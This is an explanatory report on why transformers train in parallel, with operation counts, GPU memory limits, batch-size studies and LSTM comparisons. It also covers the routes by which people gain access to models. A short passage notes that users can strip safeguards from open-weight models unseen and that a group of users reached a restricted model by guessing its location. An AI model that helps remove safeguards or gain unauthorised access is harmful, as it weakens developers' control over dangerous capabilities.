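# The transformer's parallel training, the commercial growth of language models, and control over who gets access

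## How language models are trained, run and released

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making these predictions one after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Nearly all of today's models are transformers, a neural network design that researchers, most of them at Google, published in 2017.

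A transformer can train on every position in a text at once, which the recurrent networks that previously dominated language work could not do. In the usual account of how language models spread, this made very large models affordable, companies quickly offered them to the public, and their rapid spread made it hard to control who can use the dangerous abilities that come with the useful ones. Each step sounds plausible, but any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

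### Predicting the next token

Before a model can use a text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A vocabulary typically has tens of thousands of tokens.

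Training compares those probabilities with the actual text. In the standard formula, which Hanada (2026) sets out in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, the model's error on a text is the sum of −log *p* over the positions, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A position adds nothing to the sum if the model was certain of the right token, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a chance of one in a hundred. The training program then slightly adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network (often billions), to lower the sum, and repeats this over the whole collection of texts. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains each next token, so developers could move from small annotated datasets to text from all over the internet.

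This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

Running a model, called inference, does not change its weights. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This process, called decoding, produces one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so a suitably designed network can process many tokens at once.

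### Why graphics chips need many operations at once

Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers as computers store them. Most developers train on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. One such chip, NVIDIA's H100, can perform at most about 989 trillion FLOPs per second, and it approaches that rate only when it has many independent operations to do at the same time.

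In *All About Rooflines* (2025), part of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, Austin and colleagues explain the main reason chips run more efficiently when they process many tokens at once. A chip has to fetch weights from its memory before it can calculate with them. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, and it could carry out roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A weight in the common 16-bit format takes up two bytes, and each token needs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. With only one token to process, the chip therefore does one operation for each byte it fetches, and its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time. With about 300 tokens, it can use each fetched weight 300 times, which is enough to keep those units busy.

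NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives figures for the same effect. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs 315 operations per byte when it processes 512 examples together, but only one when it processes a single example. As a second reason, the guide explains that a GPU covers the delay between one step and the next by switching to other work, so a single chain of dependent steps leaves almost all of the chip idle, however much arithmetic the chain contains.

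This calculation is the same whether the 300 tokens come from one text or from 300 different texts. This qualifies the usual account, because even a network that has to process each text in order can process many texts at once.

### From recurrent networks to the transformer

Good prediction needs context. A model that only counts three-word sequences has just "city in" to go on when it continues "London is the biggest city in", and may well produce "India", as Hanada points out. Recurrent networks dealt with this by carrying a summary forward. The network reads the first token and computes a list of numbers, the hidden state. It then combines that state with the second token to get a new state, and so on to the end of the text:

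*h*ₜ = σ(*W* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *U* *e*ₜ + *b*)

Here *h*ₜ is the state after token *t*, *e*ₜ is the token in numerical form, *W*, *U* and *b* are weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. The weights are the same at every step.

The state has a fixed size, so new information displaces old. A plain recurrent network typically loses information within about ten steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds gates that control what the state keeps, discards and takes in, and a well-trained one can hold information for several hundred steps. Both networks must compute their states in order, because *h*₁₀₀ depends on *h*₉₉, so even a computer with a thousand idle processors has to work them out one at a time.

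For translation, researchers joined two recurrent networks. The first read the source sentence, and the second started from the first's final state and wrote the translation. Before 2017, attention was an addition to this design. It let the second network draw on all of the first network's states, giving more weight to those that mattered for the next word. This reduced forgetting, because the whole sentence no longer had to fit into one final state. But both networks were still recurrent, so they had to process words in order.

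*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which kept attention but removed recurrence. It was also tested on machine translation, from English into German and French, and a smaller version trained in twelve hours on eight GPUs. In self-attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each position, each of which is a list of numbers. It multiplies one position's query with the keys of all positions to get scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Within a layer, the calculation for one position does not depend on the result for another, so a GPU can process the whole text in a few large matrix multiplications. The layers still run in order, but their number (six in each half of the 2017 model) does not grow with the length of the text.

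For next-token prediction, the network also needs a mask that sets the weight of all later positions to zero. Each position then uses only itself and earlier positions, so one pass over a text can predict the next token at every position without that token influencing the prediction. The drawback is that the number of comparisons between positions grows with the square of the text's length.

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, describes two earlier translation models, ByteNet and ConvS2S, that already processed positions in parallel. Both were built on convolutions (operations that combine neighbouring positions) and needed more operations to connect positions that were further apart. The transformer processes positions in parallel during training and when reading existing text, but it wrote its translations one token at a time, as recurrent networks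 did.

### Routes to a model

A trained model is in practice a file of weights and the code to run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes deployment, which puts a system into use, from release, which makes the underlying model accessible to others. People can gain use of a model or its abilities in six ways, some of which don't require the developer's consent.

The most familiar way to release a model is through a consumer product, such as a chat website, with the model running on the developer's computers. A programming interface, or API, lets other software use the model, so another company can build it into its own service. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface, training it a little further on their own examples. In all these arrangements the model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights and can filter requests,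 cut off a customer or fix a fault for everyone at once.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. Most such models are not "open source", because their developers withhold the training code and data. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, investigated an intrusion in July 2026, it ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) cites as a benefit that no attacker data or related credentials left the company's systems. Users can also train open-weight models on their own machines, so a malicious user can remove a model's safeguards without any provider seeing it.

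Theft or a leak can produce the same result against the developer's wishes. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. Outsiders can also gain access to a model without copying it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who reached a restricted model, reportedly by guessing its location. A developer can block this kind of access once it finds out, but it can't cut off access to a copied file.

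Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so it works even when the model is available only through an API. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them, in some cases with as few as 1,000 examples. The method cannot improve on the best existing abilities, since it depends on a teacher that already has them, but it can spread them cheaply. The last route is to train one's own model. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it.

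### Deployment risk

Deployment risk is harm that arises once a model is in use. The most discussed part is misuse. For example, a system that writes working code can also help to write malware. A model can also do harm that nobody intends. If many people and companies rely on the same model, a flaw in it turns up in all their work. Developers who build on open weights also inherit any weaknesses in those weights.

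Publishing a model's weights adds a risk because nobody can undo the release. A hosting site can delete its copy of a dangerous open-weight model, which will stop many casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the file can keep it and share it. The developer also cannot make those people install a corrected version.

How much harm a release adds depends on what people could already do. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the term "marginal risk" for the increase over the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. This is the right comparison for a single release, but it can mislead across a series, because each model may add only a little risk to the one before while the total keeps rising.

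### Four links and three gains

Short versions of the usual account are common. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide to the pitfalls of chatbots, says the transformer's parallel processing made it possible to train much larger models quickly. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) likewise attributes progress to bigger models, more data and above all more parallel computation, though it argues that some problems can be solved only with more sequential steps. These statements describe a mechanism, but finding out how much it mattered requires a different kind of evidence for each link between parallel training, commercial growth and control over access.

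| Link | Claim | Evidence that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel training | A transformer can process all positions of a known text at once, and a recurrent network cannot | Operation counts; experiments that train both kinds of network under like conditions |
| Affordable scale | Parallel training made very large models affordable | Controlled experiments; records of the computation and cost of real training runs |
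| Fast deployment | Affordable models reached many users quickly | Prices of running models; surveys and usage records |
| Harder access control | Fast spread made it harder to decide who can use dangerous capabilities | Capability tests; incident reports; cases of restricted access |

A transformer can be trained efficiently in parallel, but answering can still take a lot of computation because the model generates text one token at a time. This matters more now. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, including long chains of intermediate reasoning that a model also has to generate token by token. The number of people who use a model also doesn't determine who controls it. More than a billion people could use a closed model while one company keeps the weights, and a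 model with few users may be on thousands of private machines.

The first two links also involve a confusion between three kinds of gain. An architecture may reach the same accuracy with fewer floating-point operations (FLOPs). It may raise utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the computation achieves. Or it may shorten the elapsed time of a training run.

A training run of 10²¹ FLOPs on one H100 takes about 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. At 10 per cent, it takes about 117 days and the rental bill is four times as high. An architecture that learned twice as much per operation would need half the FLOPs and would finish in under 15 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the work divides perfectly among 29 chips, the original run at 40 per cent utilisation takes about a day, for the same rental bill as on one chip.

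Actual utilisation in the largest training runs is between 40 and 70 per cent, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), and those runs still typically take several months. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) estimates that training on a trillion tokens would take years for a plain LSTM, compared with weeks for a current language model. If that is right, the difference in time would be reason enough for a company to choose the transformer. It does not settle how much more the LSTM would cost. A recurrent network that processes thousands of texts in parallel may keep its chips fairly busy and still finish late, because extra chips cannot shorten a sequence of steps that must happen in order.

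## What operation counts show about training in parallel

A computation takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, however many processors work on it. Two networks can therefore do the same amount of arithmetic in very different amounts of time. The transformer shortened the chain, and how much time this saves depends on the chip, the length of the texts and how many texts the chip processes together.

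### Why a recurrent network has to wait

In general form, a recurrent network computes

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is token *t* in numerical form and *f* is the same function at every position. The training text supplies every *x*ₜ from the start but none of the states, so a text of *n* tokens takes *n* steps.

Training then needs the gradient, which tells how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. This calculation runs through the text backwards. A change in *h*₄ affects the prediction at position 4 directly, and it affects all later predictions through *h*₅. If *g*ₜ is the effect of *h*ₜ on the total error, the chain rule gives

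*g*ₜ = *a*ₜ + *J*ₜ₊₁ᵀ *g*ₜ₊₁

where *a*ₜ is the direct effect at position *t* and *J*ₜ₊₁ holds the derivatives of *h*ₜ₊₁ with respect to *h*ₜ. So *g*₄ has to wait for *g*₅, and the backward pass takes another *n* steps. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one layer goes through 8,192 steps in a fixed order before the weights can change once.

Much of the arithmetic lies outside this chain. In the usual recurrence, *W* multiplies the previous state and *U* multiplies the token. The product *U* *x*ₜ does not involve the state, so the software can compute it for many positions in one matrix multiplication. It can also combine the weight gradients over the whole text once it has all the states and *g*ₜ. NVIDIA's *Recurrent Layers User's Guide* lists these cases for the LSTM. If a layer's input and state have the same size, its training arithmetic falls into six equal parts: a forward pass, a backward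 pass and a weight gradient for each of *W* and *U*. Only the forward and backward passes through *W* must run one position at a time, so the software can combine the other two thirds of the arithmetic across positions.

Stacked layers can also overlap in time. While the upper layer processes position *t*, the lower layer can process *t* + 1, because the upper layer needs only the lower layer's state at *t* and its own state at *t* − 1. Eight layers can then process 4,096 tokens in 4,103 rounds rather than 32,768. NVIDIA's software overlaps layers automatically when they are too small to fill a chip by themselves. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the text. Parallel scans and Newton's method can reduce the number of sequential steps for some recurrences, as *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma et al., 2026) explains, but the standard way to evaluate an LSTM is sequential.

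### Why a transformer can predict every token at once

Vaswani and colleagues write attention as

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*ₖ) *V*

*Q*, *K* and *V* are tables that hold the queries, keys and values, with one row for each position. Multiplying *Q* by the transpose of *K* gives an *n* × *n* table of scores, one for each pair of positions. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, which gives the weights for averaging the values.

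The length of a key, *d*ₖ, is 64 in the 2017 model. Each score is a sum of *d*ₖ products, so scores tend to be larger when keys are longer. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave the softmax with extremely small gradients, so they divided the scores by √*d*ₖ to prevent this.

The causal mask, which hides later positions, replaces their scores with −∞ before the softmax, and *e* to the power of −∞ is zero. On the text "Rain fell on the roof", the network then makes four predictions in one pass:

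| Position | Tokens available | Token to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rain | fell |
| 2 | Rain fell | on |
| 3 | Rain fell on | the |
| 4 | Rain fell on the | roof |

Each prediction starts from the actual text. If the network gives "on" a low probability at position 2, this adds to the error, but position 3 still receives "on" rather than the network's guess.

A recurrent network also receives the correct tokens during training. But each step requires the network's own previous state, which no training text contains.

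### Counting the operations

The 2017 paper compares layer types by three counts. In the table, *n* is the number of tokens and *d* is how many numbers represent each position. The notation O(…) describes how a count grows, ignoring constant factors, so O(1) means the count does not grow with the length of the text.

| Layer | Arithmetic | Sequential operations | Longest path between two positions |
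|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | O(*n*²*d*) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(*nd*²) | O(*n*) | O(*n*) |

The number of sequential operations is O(1) only if a matrix multiplication counts as one operation. A chip must add *n* terms for each weighted average, which takes about log₂ *n* rounds if it adds them in pairs. For 4,096 tokens, that is 12 rounds, compared with 4,096 steps in the recurrent layer.

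Path length, the number of steps a signal takes between two positions, matters more for learning than for speed. In a recurrent network, the effect of token 1 on the prediction at position 100 passes through 99 updates. If each update weakened the signal by a tenth, only about 0.003 per cent would be left. Self-attention connects any two positions directly.

According to the arithmetic column, self-attention needs less arithmetic than recurrence when the text has fewer than *d* tokens. In the smaller 2017 model, *d* is 512. For a 50-token sentence, the count is about 1.3 million for self-attention (*n*²*d*) and about 13 million for recurrence (*nd*²). For a text of 4,096 tokens, self-attention needs eight times as much arithmetic as recurrence.

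But the table leaves out much of a transformer's arithmetic. Each layer also computes the queries, keys and values and combines the results, which takes about 8*d*² operations per token. Its small feed-forward network takes another 16*d*² in the 2017 design, and the scores and weighted averages add 4*nd*. An LSTM layer of the same width needs about 16*d*², so a transformer layer does more arithmetic at every text length. The scores and weighted averages make up more than half of the transformer layer's arithmetic only when *n* is more than six times *d*, or about 49,000 tokens when *d* is 8,192.

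With a *d* of 512 and a text of 4,096 tokens, the transformer layer performs about 3.5 times as many operations per token as the LSTM layer, so parallel training does not reduce the amount of arithmetic. The transformer layer can still finish sooner because the chip can carry out nearly all of its operations at the same time. Operation counts cannot show whether it also learns more from each operation.

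### One text on one chip

An LSTM layer with 4,096 units has a recurrent matrix *W* made of four blocks of 4,096 × 4,096 weights. These 67 million weights take up 134 megabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 needs about 40 microseconds to read them from memory. Multiplying them with the state for one token takes 134 million operations, or about 0.14 microseconds at the chip's peak rate. When the layer processes a single text, the arithmetic units are therefore idle for nearly all of the 40 microseconds.

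The next step needs the same weights again, and the chip has to read them again. A transformer can apply a matrix of the same size to all 4,096 tokens after reading it once. These are the times for a forward pass through that one matrix:

| Case | Time spent reading weights | Time spent on arithmetic | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one text | 164 ms | 0.56 ms | 164 ms |
| Transformer, one text | 0.04 ms | 0.56 ms | 0.56 ms |
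| LSTM, 300 texts together | 164 ms | 167 ms | 167 ms |

The first two cases involve the same arithmetic, but one takes almost 300 times as long. The difference is smaller for the whole LSTM layer, because the software can combine two thirds of the layer's training arithmetic across positions. If the remaining third takes about 300 times as long, the whole layer takes about 100 times as long.

With a batch of 300 texts, the LSTM uses each weight 300 times for each time it is read from memory, and its time per text falls to 0.56 milliseconds, the same as the transformer's. The chip is kept busy, so a developer who pays by the hour pays no more per token than with the transformer. But no text in the batch is finished before 164 milliseconds. Adding chips can reduce this time only if the matrix is divided among them, and they then have to exchange results after each of the 4,096 steps.

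NVIDIA's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100 in the 16-bit format, but this figure assumes that the chip can skip zeros, which requires matrices with a suitable pattern of zeros. Ordinary matrices get half that speed, which puts the threshold at 295 tokens, or about 300. Including the bytes for the layer's inputs and outputs raises it to about 325 in this example. How To Scale Your Model notes that an H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85 per cent of its stated peak, which lowers the threshold again.

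Other chips have thresholds of a similar size. For the older V100, NVIDIA's guide recommends processing more than 128 texts together in a recurrent layer. For the newer Rubin, NVIDIA lists 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations and 19.2 trillion bytes per second, which gives a threshold of 208 tokens. The threshold rises to about 456 tokens in the 8-bit format, because Rubin's arithmetic rate more than quadruples while the bytes per weight only halve.

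A recurrent network needs fewer texts at a time if its weights stay on the chip between steps. In 2016, *Persistent RNNs* reported 2.8 trillion operations per second with four texts at a time on a Titan X, a much slower GPU than the H100. This works only for small layers. In NVIDIA's example, with texts of 256 tokens and 64 texts at a time, the method is available for layers of up to 1,024 units. The H100 has a 50-megabyte cache, according to NVIDIA (2022). Even with nothing else in it, the cache could hold the recurrent weights of only one LSTM layer of about 2,500 units.

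### Larger batches and the memory they need

Developers can give a recurrent network more work per step by processing more texts at once, which works well when the texts are short. Vaswani and colleagues trained on batches of about 25,000 tokens in each language, spread over eight GPUs. If sentences average 25 tokens, each batch held about 1,000 sentences, or 125 per GPU. With those batches, a recurrent network would have had nearly as many texts per step as NVIDIA recommends for the V100.

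Memory makes it harder to train an LSTM on many long texts at once. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the chip has to store them or compute them again. An LSTM layer with 4,096 units keeps about six numbers per unit at each position: the state, the memory cell and four gate values. For 300 texts of 4,096 tokens, a single layer needs about 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. A transformer stores more numbers per token, but one text can keep the chip busy, so it needs to store them for far fewer tokens. "Attention Is All You Need" noted in 2017 that memory limits batching across examples as texts get longer.

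Developers can reduce this memory use in two ways. They can discard activations and recompute them, which requires extra arithmetic. Or they can cut texts into segments and stop the gradient at the start of each one. With segments of 128 tokens, the 60 gigabytes shrink to about 2, but the network no longer receives a training signal about anything before the segment.

Shortly before very large transformers took over, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) of Baidu estimated in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* what an LSTM language model of comparable size would require. They measured smaller training runs and extrapolated to a model with 23.8 billion weights and 77 billion words of text. Training it on 128 texts at a time would take 272 gigabytes of memory, while the best chips then had 32. One pass through the data would take a single chip about 84 years.

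After slimming down the design, they projected that 1,024 chips could complete a pass in 6.2 days at 34 per cent utilisation, with each update using 131,072 texts. This projection still ignored the memory limit. To bring the model closer to fitting in memory, they spread its layers over groups of four chips, which raised the total to 2,048 chips and lowered utilisation to 14.5 per cent.

These are projections for hardware of that time, not measurements from a real run. They suggest that recurrence itself would not have left the chips idle. The larger problems were memory and the enormous batch size, though Hestness and colleagues thought such batches might become feasible with future techniques.

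### The critical batch size

Weight updates also have to happen in sequence, even in a transformer. After each batch, the training program averages the gradient over all the texts in the batch and changes the weights once, and the next batch has to start from the changed weights. The smaller 2017 transformer went through 100,000 such updates at about 0.4 seconds each.

A larger batch gives a more accurate average gradient, so training needs fewer updates. Up to what researchers call the critical batch size, doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates, and the model learns as much per token as before. Beyond that size, part of the extra computation is wasted because the average is already accurate enough that more texts barely change it.

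Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, trained 168,160 models to see how far larger batches help. They counted the updates needed to reach a fixed error and tuned the training settings separately for each batch size, because settings that suit small batches can make large ones look worse than they are. For every combination of network, data and training method, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of updates, then gave diminishing returns, and eventually brought no benefit.

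In the study, a transformer could make use of larger batches than an LSTM trained on the same collection of about 30 million sentences. This counts against the reply that recurrent networks only need bigger batches, since the LSTM depends on them more but gained less from them. However, this is a single comparison with one LSTM configuration. Narrow transformers could also use larger batches than wide ones could.

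Newer measurements put the limit for transformers in the millions of tokens. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B saved at various points in training. They trained each copy for 2 billion more tokens with several batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the error. This critical size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. It was similar for both models, although one is seven times as large. By starting with small batches and increasing them during the run, they trained the smaller model with 43 per cent fewer updates and a slightly lower error.

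The exact limit depends on how it is measured and on the amount of training text. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the limit grows mostly with the number of training tokens, and warns that the largest batch a developer can run may not be the best one. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) quotes a formula that puts the critical batch at 22.91 × *D*^0.47 tokens for *D* training tokens. This gives about 1.2 million tokens for 10.4 billion training tokens and about 10 million for a trillion, though a trillion is well beyond the range in which that paper applied the formula. But *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested a different training method on 10.4 billion tokens and found that a batch of 2 million still did almost no harm.

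Even the highest of these limits, 17 million tokens, allows a recurrent network only 13 copies of its weights when texts are 4,096 tokens long. Each copy needs 300 such texts, or 1.2 million tokens, to keep an H100 busy. A transformer needs only about 300 tokens per copy, so the same limit would allow more than 50,000 copies, although communication between the chips becomes a bottleneck long before that. Cutting the texts into segments of 128 tokens would let the recurrent network use over 400 copies, but would again shorten the training signal.

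Larger batches can keep chips busy, but they use up the parallelism that a developer would otherwise use to finish training sooner. A single text gives a transformer enough work to occupy one chip, so the developer can use nearly the whole batch to spread training across more chips.

### What a single pass cannot compute

The short chain also limits, in theory, what a transformer can compute in one pass. Some problems seem to require many steps in order, and a transformer performs only a fixed number of them in each pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) made this limit precise in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by comparing transformers with circuits.

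A circuit here is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into output bits, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate checks whether the number of ones among its inputs is at least, or at most, a given number. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Enough processors could solve these problems in constant time.

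Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can reproduce everything a transformer computes in one pass. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the number of bits in each value grows at most with the logarithm of the text length, and that the functions inside each layer can be computed with little memory, which is true of ordinary feed-forward networks. The circuits are "uniform", meaning that one simple program can construct the circuit for any text length.

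The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit. A value with so few bits has a limited number of possible forms, so a circuit of depth three can have a gate for each one and in effect look up the answer. Attention also has to add up values from all *n* positions, which threshold circuits can do at constant depth. Each layer therefore adds a fixed amount of depth, however long the text is.

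Most complexity theorists expect TC⁰ to be smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in a reasonable time. If it is, no such transformer can solve certain familiar problems exactly in one pass for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal mention solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given sentence. Loo and colleagues add the problem of working out the combined effect of a long list of rearrangements. Their example depends on a similar conjecture, that TC⁰ differs from a class called NC¹.

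One example task is to find the final order of five cups in a row after a list of instructions for rearranging them. A recurrent network can keep track of the current order, which is one of only 120, and update it after each instruction. This requires one step per instruction, which the network has. A transformer has to get from the whole list to the final order in a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

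The result concerns exact solutions for inputs that grow without limit, so it does not show that transformers fail at such tasks in practice. A transformer may handle short lists, and one with more layers may handle longer lists. Greater numerical precision does not seem to help, because *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to precision far beyond practical use.

Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that there is a more general "parallelism tradeoff", in which any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. They add that these limits may help learning by ruling out some solutions, but say they have no evidence for this.

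The proof covers one pass, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that it does not apply to a model that reads its own previous output. A model does this when it writes out intermediate steps. It can write down the order of the cups after the first instruction, then read that order and apply the second, and so on. Each pass has only a simple task, and the written text carries the result forward as the hidden state does in a recurrent network. The computation is again a chain of steps that grows with the number of instructions.

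Training can avoid that chain if the training text already contains the intermediate steps, because the mask lets the transformer learn to predict all of them at once. If developers instead let the model work out its own steps and reward it for correct answers, it first has to generate those steps one token at a time.

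## Experiments comparing transformers with the networks they replaced

Researchers have to train both transformers and older networks to compare how much each learns per operation. Published estimates of the transformer's advantage range from about 7 times to several hundred times. They vary so much partly because researchers compared the transformer with different older networks, and partly because its advantage seems to grow with the amount of computation.

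### The 2017 translation results

Vaswani and colleagues scored their translations with BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches a human one. A program works out what share of the single words in the machine translation also occur in the human translation, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The score is

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

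where *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four shares and *B* is a penalty for translations that are too short. Suppose the human translation is "Rain fell on the old roof" and the machine writes "Rain fell on the roof". All five words match, as do three of the four pairs, two of the three triples and one of the two sequences of four. The shares combine to 0.71, the missing word gives a penalty of 0.82, and the score is 58. In practice, the program adds up the matches over a whole test set. A good translation can score low because it uses different words, so BLEU is mainly useful for comparing systems on the same test.

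These are some of the scores from 2017, with estimated training costs in FLOPs:

| System | English-German score | Cost | English-French score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
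| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

GNMT was Google's earlier translation system. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks.

The larger transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. On English-German, it scored 3.8 points more than GNMT with the same estimated amount of training computation. On English-French, it scored 1.9 points more than GNMT, which used about six times as much computation. (The paper's text gives the transformer's French score as 41.0 rather than 41.8, which would put it just below the best ensembles but above every other individual network.) The smaller transformer beat all the older systems on English-German with a seventh of GNMT's computation, but scored lower than GNMT on English-French.

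Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of operations by multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed rate for each type of GPU. For the larger transformer, that is 302,400 seconds × 8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion operations per second, or 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The assumed rate did not depend on the network, so if a recurrent network left its GPUs idle half the time, the estimate would count the idle time as calculation.

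The FLOP figures in the table therefore measure chip time, adjusted for the speed of the chip. They are a reasonable guide to the cost of renting the chips, but they cannot show whether the transformer needed less arithmetic or used its chips more fully, or how long the older systems took to train. At the speed the paper assumes for the K80, an older GPU, GNMT's 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs could mean 95 days on one chip or one day on 95 chips.

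The comparison with ConvS2S suggests that parallel training does not fully explain the transformer's advantage. ConvS2S also trained in parallel, but on English-French translation it took 6.5 times as much computation to train as the larger transformer and scored lower.

### Where in a text the LSTM fell behind

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared LSTMs and transformers on texts longer than the single sentences that translation systems mostly work on. They trained both on 1,024-token stretches of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and measured the prediction error at different positions in the stretch.

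Near the start of a text, the LSTMs did as well as transformers with a similar number of weights. But the LSTMs stopped improving within about the first 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving through all 1,024 tokens. A likely reason is that an LSTM's state has a fixed size.

The transformer's measured advantage therefore depends on the length of the test texts. About 90 per cent of the positions in a 1,024-token text lie beyond the point where the LSTMs stopped improving, while a 50-token sentence ends before that point. Kaplan and colleagues also compared networks by number of weights rather than by training computation, so their result does not show how much more computation an LSTM would need.

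### Small changes to the transformer since 2017

The compute-equivalent gain compares efficiency more directly. It is how many times more computation the older method needs to match the newer one's result. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that methods for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient by this measure between 2014 and 2023. The estimate left open which changes were responsible.

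In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with ablations, in which researchers change one part of a system and retrain it to see how much that part matters. Their baseline was a transformer with 3.6 million weights, and they measured how much computation each version needed to reduce the loss, the average error per token, to 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 200.

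No single change brought a twofold gain. The normalisation step keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and moving it from after each part of a layer to before it reduced the computation by a factor of 1.87. A newer optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, gave a factor of 1.67, and a newer way to encode each token's position gave a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for the size of the weight adjustments made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

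The gains from separate changes also did not multiply. If they had, undoing four of the changes together should have produced a 3.55-fold loss, but the measured loss was only 1.33-fold. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate estimates multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a replacement part fits badly with the rest of a modern system, so the test exaggerates how much the original part contributed.

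### A gap that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had between 1.6 and 20.5 million. To reach a loss of 5.3, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer. To reach a loss of 4.4, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 80 for the right token, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. Both figures come from curves fitted to the results. Individual training runs would give 5.9 instead of 7.9 for a loss of 5.3.

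The fitted curves have the form

*L* − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^−α

where *L* is the loss and *C* the training compute in FLOPs. The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the error falls as compute grows. It is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times more compute removes about 19 per cent of the avoidable error in a transformer and 14 per cent in an LSTM.

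This looks like a small difference, but the LSTM has to make up for it with more compute each time. If both networks are to reach the same loss, the two curves give

*C*(LSTM) ∝ *C*(transformer)^(0.093/0.067) ≈ *C*(transformer)^1.39

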